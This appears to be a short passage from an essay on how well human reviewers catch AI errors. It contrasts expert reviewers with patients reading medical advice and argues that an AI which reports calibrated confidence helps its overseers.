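In the first row, the reviewer recognises errors equally well on every item and misses them only by looking in the wrong places, so humanlike errors are easier to catch. This is probably closer to the situation of a specialist with plenty of time and the original documents. In the second row, the reviewer easily recognises errors on easy items but can barely tell right from wrong on hard ones. Humanlike errors fall on the hard items, where the reviewer is least able to see them. This is probably closer to the situation of a patient reading medical advice.

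A system can be predictable without being humanlike, as calculators are. An AI that reported its confidence accurately would give overseers much of the benefit of predictability, and its errors could still differ from theirs. Jain and colleagues' AI rater was fairly well calibrated, and its reports of low confidence directed people to sentences they could judge better than it could.
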